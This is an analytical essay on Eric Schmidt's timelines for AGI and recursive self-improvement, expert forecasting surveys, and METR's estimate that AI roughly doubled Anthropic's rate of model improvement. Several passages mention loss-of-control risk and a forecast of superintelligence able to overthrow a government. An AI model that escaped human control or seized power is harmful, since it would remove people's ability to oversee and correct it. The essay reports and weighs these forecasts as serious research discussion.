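In ordinary training, engineers choose an objective, J, which scores the model's output. A computer then changes the model's parameters, θ (theta), in small steps:

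θ_new = θ_old + η · ∇J(θ_old)

Here ∇J is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. After enough steps the model scores well on J, but the rule doesn't change J itself.

A learning problem is non-stationary when its target changes over time. A shop's recommendation system faces a mild case because customers' tastes drift. Schmidt meant a harder case, in which the system would have to change its own objectives. In creative work, he said, "you need to be able to change the objectives as you're doing them".

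His relativity example shows why this is difficult. The physics books of 1902 treated time as the same for every observer, so a model trained to agree with them would have lost points for proposing Einstein's idea. Engineers could have told it to fit the results of experiments instead, but then they would have made the important choice themselves. They could also add a higher objective that scores the system's choice of objectives, but somebody would still have to choose that higher objective.

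A good reply to this is that natural selection had, in effect, a single fixed standard, leaving descendants, and it produced people who choose their own problems. A long enough search with a fixed objective can therefore produce a mind whose aims change. Schmidt considered a similar route, a brute-force search using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He rejected it because the number of combinations would make the cost "insane" when the industry was already running out of electricity.

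So his objection is at least partly about price, which worried him less by March 2026. According to The Singju Post, he said at the Abundance Summit that American investors could raise $5 trillion over five years for data centres, and that he and a team who had worked on the question for years had seen no sign of the scaling curves flattening. He was sure that a limit existed. But more money helps only so much with a search of this kind, because ten successive choices with ten options each make ten billion combinations, and each further choice multiplies that by ten.

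The missing breakthrough, AI that can set its own objectives, matters less for the early part of the San Francisco consensus. The million AI researchers in Schmidt's illustration work towards a fixed target, a higher score on tests that people have chosen, so they could speed up AI research a good deal without learning to set their own objectives. His doubt applies to the last stage, where the system is supposed to solve problems that all of humanity could not. It would apply earlier if the best research ideas also depend on changing the question, as people who stress research taste suspect.

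In Riyadh, however, Diamandis described a world five years away in which AI could "solve everything", and Schmidt thought it likely, with mathematics and software advancing first. Li disagreed that AI would solve all the fundamental problems of mathematics, physics and chemistry in five years.

Schmidt also parted from the strongest form of the consensus on the role of humans. He called it "highly unlikely" that they would be largely absent from the process, and he thought a humanlike breakout of machine intelligence unlikely. He expected a different kind of intelligence, with the gains coming from people's judgement combined with a supercomputer's memory and speed. This is hard to reconcile with his account, given within five months of this one, of a company that switches on a million agents and watches them pull ahead.

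### A week of reviews

In March 2026 Schmidt told the Abundance Summit that he had spent the previous week on reviews of recursive self-improvement. He said scientists did not agree on the approach. There was evidence that it would work, he said, but laboratory tests had shown it only in limited cases that were "kind of demos".

He also gave the clearest description so far of what he was waiting for. Real self-improvement, he said, would mean a system that could follow an instruction such as "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned." This did not yet work. The instruction specifies no task or test of success, so the system would have to decide for itself what was worth learning. This is the Riyadh problem of changing objectives again.

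The startup programmer Schmidt described could sleep while the system worked only because he had first written a test of its results. Schmidt told the audience these systems need such a test because they "don't have common sense yet".

Schmidt also retreated slightly from his own scepticism. In Riyadh, he had said that superintelligence would probably need a breakthrough. In March, the venture capitalist Dave Blundin, who was interviewing him with Diamandis, asked whether AI needed one more big scientific breakthrough or whether scaling up existing methods would lead to self-improvement and AGI. Schmidt said it was too early to know. The two questions concern different milestones, so he may not have changed his mind, but he no longer named a lack of ideas as the likely obstacle.

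The disagreement Schmidt reported among scientists is limited evidence against a two-year date. They may disagree because nobody has a workable method or because they have several promising ones, and having several would make success more likely. Schmidt named no scientists and described none of the tests. Still, a two-year date for something that nobody yet agrees how to build is partly a guess about when someone will make a discovery, so it should have a wide margin of error.

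Schmidt's theory was that people in San Francisco feel so sure because they are programmers who have watched AI overtake them at the thing they do best. He started programming in high school and considered himself pretty good, and now, he said, "There's not a thing that I could do that it cannot do." That experience is a strong reason to believe that AI has become very good at programming, but a weaker one for believing that it will soon be as good at everything else. Schmidt warned the same audience that it was easy to convince oneself that completely human-like agents were a year or two away, and said, "We don't have the science for that yet."

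### What he said in late 2026

In October 2026 Schmidt spoke to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norges Bank Investment Management, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *HIGHLIGHTS* lists the conversation as "The Age of Agents, Superintelligence, and Why Europe Is Falling Behind". The fund's description mentions no dates.

InternetUA's Ukrainian summary *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* ("Artificial intelligence will change everything", 2026) reports that experts predict AGI in five to ten years. It doesn't identify the experts or quote Schmidt, so he may have been giving his own view, San Francisco's or that of a wider group.

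If Schmidt meant the San Francisco group, its forecast for AGI had moved back from 2028–2030 to 2031–2036 in a year and a half. That would be a remarkable reversal, since in March he had reported that the same people expected a superintelligence moment by 2029. He was more likely describing a wider group of experts, or the later forecast may use a different definition of AGI. The summary has too little detail to show that the consensus, or Schmidt's own view, has changed.

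It is better evidence about his reservations, because it repeats in detail the Riyadh argument that a model given the mathematical works available in 1902 still could not discover relativity. Schmidt said the real breakthrough would come when systems could recognise a pattern in one field and apply it in another, for example by using the laws of fluid dynamics to design new batteries. He thought they were getting nearer, and said AI had solved ten high-level mathematical problems in the previous month, all long considered unsolvable.

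Those solutions raise some doubt about his argument. If any of them borrowed a method from a distant field, AI had already done a version of what he said it could not. The objectives were still fixed, since mathematicians had posed the problems and a valid proof would settle each one. But Schmidt's example of the creative expert, which he used in both conversations, is about finding a connection between fields, and a system can do that on a problem someone else has set.

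According to InternetUA, Schmidt also says that leading companies take about six months to build a new model and two more to test it, and that the model is out of date within five months of its release. On that schedule, a lesson that developers put into the next full model may take most of a year to arrive, whereas a mathematician can use a result the same afternoon. Companies can shorten the delay by updating existing models, and a system able to learn continuously would remove it.

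Much of what Schmidt told Tangen as his own view did not depend on AGI. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, quotes Schmidt's guess that a company with 10,000 employees has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", because AI can take over coordinating everyone else. Schmidt was talking about products that companies could already buy.

A more dramatic report appeared at the end of November. According to the headline of *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026), a post on Investment Watch Blog, Schmidt finds recursive self-improvement so shocking that he cannot keep up with it, and it is "happening now". Beneath the headline are two embedded social media posts, with no transcript and no mention of where he was speaking or what he had been asked. The headline opens a quotation mark and never closes it, so readers can't tell which words are meant to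 be his.

He may well have said something like it, but even an accurate headline would be weak evidence that he had changed his mind. In the loose sense he used in April 2025, which only required AI to write some of a laboratory's code, self-improvement had been happening for at least nineteen months. The claim would reverse what he said in March only if he meant self-improvement in his stricter sense.

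In his Harvard talk, Schmidt told students that self-improvement was "not true today". He also said, "So it's happening. It's happening very quickly." In the Harvard Crimson's report, that second remark follows his account of how scaling gives AI language, agency and reasoning. A short clip of that remark, captioned as being about self-improvement, would make him appear to say the opposite of what he meant.

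The March conversation therefore remains the firmest guide to his view of self-improvement in the strict sense.

### His record and his investments

Schmidt used to expect less of AI. In 2017, while he chaired Google's parent company, Alphabet, he admitted that he had been too sceptical of it. A year earlier, DeepMind, which Google had bought, had beaten one of the world's best Go players.

In March 2026 Schmidt gave a modest account of that period. He credited Google's co-founder Larry Page with buying DeepMind for $600 million. Page had studied AI as a graduate student, and the others deferred to him. Schmidt flew to Korea for the Go match and watched a monitor on which DeepMind's estimate of its chance of winning rose slowly from 50 per cent. He said he understood the genius of the team only then. When Blundin asked whether he had realised at the time that he was present at the creation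 of today's AI, he said no.

Schmidt underestimated AI for years, which may explain why he doubles the timelines of people who did not, instead of dismissing their forecasts. The doubled timelines could still be wrong, since he may be overcorrecting for his earlier mistake. He has also made too few dated forecasts of his own for anyone to measure his accuracy.

The deadline for one forecast he relayed has passed. In April 2025 he said the industry believed that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. Eleven months later, he described programmers becoming directors of programming systems that still needed people to control them, and he expected the very best programmers to become more valuable. He saw effects on jobs in software and some customer service, but "not across the board". By his own account, the industry had been roughly right about what AI would be able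 to do but had expected it to replace programmers too soon.

Schmidt has a financial reason to want the consensus to be true. *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Schmidt owns about 1 per cent of Anthropic, one of the companies whose staff hold the belief he describes. He invested in 2021, when the company was worth $461 million, and people familiar with the matter put his investment in the tens of millions of dollars. He knew its chief executive, Dario Amodei, before Amodei co-founded it.

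The size of Schmidt's gain depends on when his Anthropic stake is valued. The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake* (2026) reports that investors expected the company to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when it went public, which would have made his share worth up to $20 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a lower valuation. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026) reports a price of $83 a share, which made the 28 per cent held by those two companies worth over $300 billion. The whole company was therefore worth a little over $1 trillion and Schmidt's 1 per cent at least $10 billion, still hundreds of times what he put in, assuming he has kept his shares. *谷歌前CEO施密特持Anthropic约1%股份* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, notes that it is unclear whether he has sold any.

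The same account lists other AI companies he has backed, including Mistral AI in France, Reflection AI and Li's World Labs. His family office, Hillspire, has links to hundreds of ventures. He also told the Abundance Summit that he had started a data-centre company with friends. He had testified to Congress that America would be short an estimated 92 gigawatts of power by 2030, which he compared to the output of about 60 nuclear plants. When the conversation turned to putting data centres in space, he said he was in favour because "I'm part owner of a rocket company".

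Given these interests, Schmidt's claims about demand for computing power deserve the most caution, since they support the case for his data centres and his rockets as well as for Anthropic. His opinion of the market deserves the same caution. According to InternetUA, he told Tangen that AI is definitely not a financial bubble, and that Anthropic's revenue was growing twice as fast as Google's ever had. He said this weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Revenue did grow quickly. Osmonbekov's article gives $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.1 billion a year earlier. But whether there is a bubble depends on future profits, and the same article reports that Anthropic would need to earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year to justify a price of $2 trillion.

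Schmidt's doubts about the dates go against his financial interest in most of these holdings. An investor in Anthropic gains little by telling an audience that superintelligence will take longer than the industry thinks, or that it probably needs an idea nobody has had, so these remarks are more believable than his enthusiasm. But they do him little harm, since four years is still soon enough to justify building data centres today. One of his investments also benefits directly from the argument that language models are not enough. In Riyadh he said the physical world would take longer to master than mathematics or software, and that this was why Li had founded World Labs, "the company of which I'm an investor".

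## How many people who work on AI share the belief?

Schmidt's phrase suggests that the people who build AI agree, and most of those at the top of the leading laboratories do. Researchers elsewhere have usually given dates decades later, though their estimates have been getting earlier. The apparent size of the gap depends a good deal on who answers the survey and how the question is worded.

### The laboratories

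In April 2025, the month Schmidt introduced the phrase, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. *AI 2027* is itself a forecast, written as a story about AI overtaking humans, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, and Hassabis's estimate of three to five years meant 2028 to 2030. Schmidt's dates for AGI therefore fairly reflected these predictions, though they were slightly cautious compared with Amodei's.

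By 2026 discussion had shifted from AGI to self-improvement. At a summit on AI agents in Berkeley in early August, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both said that recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 or 2028, according to 鲍's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进"*. 鲍 defines the term as a model redesigning its whole architecture and developing new models without help, which is close to the strict sense Schmidt used at Harvard.

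Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, was vaguer. He told the same summit that the technology was still far from this stage but would probably reach it within the next few years, and that betting against it seemed unwise. Companies could already use models to help design parts of other models, which he compared to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines.

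Sekhon also called self-improvement the core investment thesis behind the industry's spending. Google was spending about $200 billion in 2026 on data centres and related equipment, and he admitted that AI revenue did not yet support the industry's spending. Companies spending on this scale need investors to believe the forecast. The forecast may still be right, but agreement among their executives is weaker evidence for it than agreement among people with nothing at stake.

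Some of the boldest statements of 2026 are hard to count as forecasts, because the speakers said the singularity had already started but meant different things by it. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" and that Altman agreed in July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year, while Hassabis placed humanity "in the foothills". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word in 1993 to mean the point at which machines of greater than human intelligence drive progress. Clark meant that AI would speed up science until people struggled to keep pace. The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the singularity to 1 January after noticing a surge in new businesses.

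Many employees below the top have endorsed part of the belief. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, has signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Its premise is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories said it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress, and they saw a real risk of losing control. They accepted that automated research may be near but left open whether superintelligence would follow. The companies employ many times 1,171 people, and staff who thought the idea far-fetched had little reason to sign.

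Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This does not show how many of them accept the consensus's dates. A researcher could want a slowdown because they expect superintelligence in 2028, because they expect it in 2060, or because of harm that AI does now.

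The belief is most common at events that attract people who already hold it. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October conference in Berkeley attended by a few hundred researchers, executives, activists and politicians. One panel imagined AI agents setting the research agenda by the end of 2027, and most people Pariser spoke with seemed to accept that timeline. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, joked that "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." She guessed that a basic form of superintelligence was five to ten years away, which counted as cautious at the conference.

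### Surveys of wider groups

Pollsters have asked broader groups when AI will have an even chance of reaching a given milestone. The table draws on the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, on figures from the forecasting site Metaculus in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events.

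| Respondents | Date | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI conferences (2,778 in the whole survey) | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Other authors in the same survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters (nearly 2,000 responses) | February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 2033 |
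| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2023 survey shows how much the wording matters. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps researchers think of the tests they run on models when they read "task", and of colleagues and customers when they read "occupation". A writer can quote either date as the view of AI researchers. On the tasks question, respondents collectively gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, so the typical respondent regarded the San Francisco consensus's dates as unlikely but not absurd.

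All these dates have been getting earlier. The 2022 version of the survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The median forecast on Metaculus was once 50 years away, and by February 2026 forecasters there gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It also points out that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. Laboratory staff, who have money at stake and early access to models, are no more neutral a sample.

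The Forecasting Research Institute tried to choose respondents more carefully for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer questions every month. In the panel's first forecasts, the median expert expected AI in 2030 to use 7 per cent of American electricity and assist with 18 per cent of working hours. These are large changes, but they don't describe a country with superintelligence.

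In spring 2026 the panel was asked when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is easier to meet than Schmidt's, which requires the ability of the best human in each field, yet the experts' median date was about twenty years later than the latest date he reported for the consensus.

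The overall forecast is later than 2050, because that date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the chance for each date by 80 per cent gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.

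The question measured agreement as well as technology, because panellists had to predict when more than half of the panel would accept that AGI existed. A panel that is slow to be convinced makes the date later. An earlier LEAP question caused more serious confusion. It asked panellists to forecast how the panel would judge AI's progress, but the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected that these are different things. If a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance, and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, they should expect either nearly all of the panel or almost none of it to choose "rapid". A share of 30 per cent is one of the least likely results. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that its main findings stood.

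In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That contradicts the first premise in Schmidt's essay, the faith in scaling, more directly than any survey about when AGI will arrive. But someone who doubts scaling could still expect AGI soon if they think a new idea will arrive soon. Schmidt's own doubts are similar.

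The other was a pilot study of an intelligence explosion, which METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites its central question, whether AI could soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. These numbers deserve less weight than their place in an international report suggests, because the pilot had only eight experts and ten superforecasters. With eight people, one or two changing their minds can move the median a long way.

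### The dissenters' arguments

In Riyadh, Fei-Fei Li also said that AI was already superhuman in some ways, since no person can translate between dozens of languages or calculate as fast, but that she did not know whether it could ever be an Einstein or a Picasso. According to Moonshots Podcast, she answered the prediction that AI would solve everything within five years by arguing that much of science is asking the right question, and that people will keep finding new ones. She added that robots were still far from matching the dexterity of human hands.

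Later results have narrowed her argument. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems in mathematics. The papers show that much creative work consists of answering questions other people have already asked. Because mathematicians had posed these problems, the papers don't show whether AI can choose good questions.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child or a cat knows about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have taken in from text, although a person would need more than 100,000 years to read that text. He wants developers to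 build "world models", which predict what will happen in an environment and use the predictions to plan.

LeCun has also made a mathematical argument. A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, and if each fragment has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n fragments stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each fragment has a 1 per cent chance of error, an answer of 100 fragments is free of errors about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 fragments almost never is. This argument assumes that errors are permanent, but reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back. The rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish is also strong evidence against the formula. The argument about the physical world holds up better, because success at programming and mathematics doesn't count against it. At the end of 2025 LeCun left his post as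 chief AI scientist at Meta to start a company that builds world models. Li also runs a world-model company, so the two best-known sceptics of language models have a commercial interest in the debate.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection, which is that people adopt new technology slowly. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, over decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

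This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change by 2030. It is a weaker objection to self-improvement, because a few companies do most of the relevant research and can use their own new tools the same week. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world, which takes time however clever the system is.

In November 2025 they published a joint essay with their opponents, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed, mostly about whether strong AGI would come soon. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper, so the panel that forecast late dates is partly a sceptic's project, though the forecasts came from 339 other people and aren't simply his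 opinions.

### Who has been right so far

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He wrote that it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. The middle of that range is twice the promised time, the same as Schmidt's rule.

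In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. In 2025, one quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81 per cent, and another quarter had put it at 30 per cent. Schmidt was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

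Forecasters also underestimated progress on programming tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best model to score 33 per cent on a set of 15 hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving only five problems, and two more or fewer would have changed its score by about 13 percentage points. But forecasters also underestimated progress on several larger tests.

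Their economic forecasts were more accurate. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. So forecasters who greatly underestimated how fast test scores would rise could still be right that AI able to do nearly every office job is a long way off. Their record is a good reason to expect such AI sooner than the experts predict, but it doesn't establish how much sooner.

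Some people now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast popular with AI researchers, would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Three days earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, a co-author, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three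 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within a year on the current path, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*.

These opinions are not all independent. Patel and the forecasters both relied heavily on METR's new estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for helping him research and write his essay. People in this circle read the same evidence and talk to one another, so several revised dates in one month are weaker evidence than the number of names suggests.

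### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on 27 November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that he had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he had thought. Their main difference was over the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20. Erdil's own words were "maybe 10-20%" over the next three years.

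The gap comes from a dispute over whether software can keep improving quickly on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil doubts that the feedback would last through the many tenfold gains needed to fit something like ten years of progress into six months, and he thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. He expects current weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data that models need to learn, to disappear quickly once that acceleration begins.

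Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which makes him a sceptic by Berkeley standards. He works for a leading laboratory, while Kokotajlo left one, so a person's employer is a poor guide to their forecast. Erdil's forecast has probably moved closer to the San Francisco consensus, since Patel titled his April 2025 episode of the same podcast "AGI is Still 30 Years Away".

Both men thought that 20 and 50 per cent were not very far apart, that either was high enough to require a serious plan, and that no such plan existed. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30 per cent of experts say an aeroplane will explode, the other 70 per cent are no reason to board. The comparison is persuasive about taking the risk seriously, but less so about what to do, because halting AI development would mean giving up far more than skipping a flight does. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while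 Kokotajlo thinks that humans will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. They also disagree about how well future AI would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current systems are mostly pleasant.

Their predictions for 2027 differ enough that events could show which is more accurate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online video game store, and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

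## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI has very probably begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, and that AI was the main reason. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own research.

People disagree partly because they use "self-improvement" to mean three different things. AI can assist research, making people faster while they still choose the problems and judge the results. AI can also automate research, doing everything from choosing experiments to producing the finished model, while people still set the target, such as a higher score on a set of tests. Schmidt's million agents would work this way. Or a system could decide for itself what was worth learning, which Schmidt said in March 2026 he was waiting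 for. A laboratory can become much faster through assistance alone, and it could automate all its research without building anything that sets its own goals.

### Eighty per cent of the code

When Schmidt said in April 2025 that self-improvement was under way, his evidence was that computers generated 10 to 20 per cent of the code in OpenAI's and Anthropic's research programmes. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software, according to Tom's Hardware. Across Google as a whole, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent a year later and then to 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Both trends are steep, but Google was already above Schmidt's range six months before he gave it, probably because companies count differently,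 so comparisons between companies are unreliable.

A share of code is not a measure of speed. Suppose that writing code takes up a fraction p of a researcher's time, and that AI makes this part of the job s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding took 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if coding were instant, the gain would stay below 1.7, because the researcher would still have to decide what to try, wait for the training run and work out why it failed. This is Amdahl's law. Faster coding can double a researcher's speed only if coding took more than half of their time.

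Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time it saves. In a study listed among METR's research notes, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed their project's automated tests.

Code volume has a different problem as a measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as before, but its *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. People also use AI to write code for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore distinguished speed from value when designing a survey of AI users. A researcher who gets a chart-drawing tool in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a day only if they would have built the tool anyway.

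Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them don't settle the matter either. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them faster. Today's tools are far better, so the trial doesn't show whether AI helps now, but it does show that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR (2026) judged in May that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

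Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tries to define what a fourfold gain from Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, would mean. On one natural reading, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without it. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, considered a gain of that kind very unlikely.

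Tests of particular skills are better evidence of what the models can do. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A laboratory's real training code probably has much less room for improvement than a test exercise, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely. Anthropic produced all these figures itself and published them days after filing to go public.

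### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure how fast the models themselves are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement in detail. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

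The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

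When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them understates its progress.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and that other causes had probably played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On the simplest reading, if AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

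AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. These models, which people invented, brought a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's earlier period already includes more than half a year of such models, and they can hardly explain all of a further doubling.

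Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can also mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. METR's figure of 1.9 avoids this problem because it tracks one company.

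Most of the evidence that would settle the question is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers. The evidence METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) highlights METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, a conclusion outsiders cannot check.

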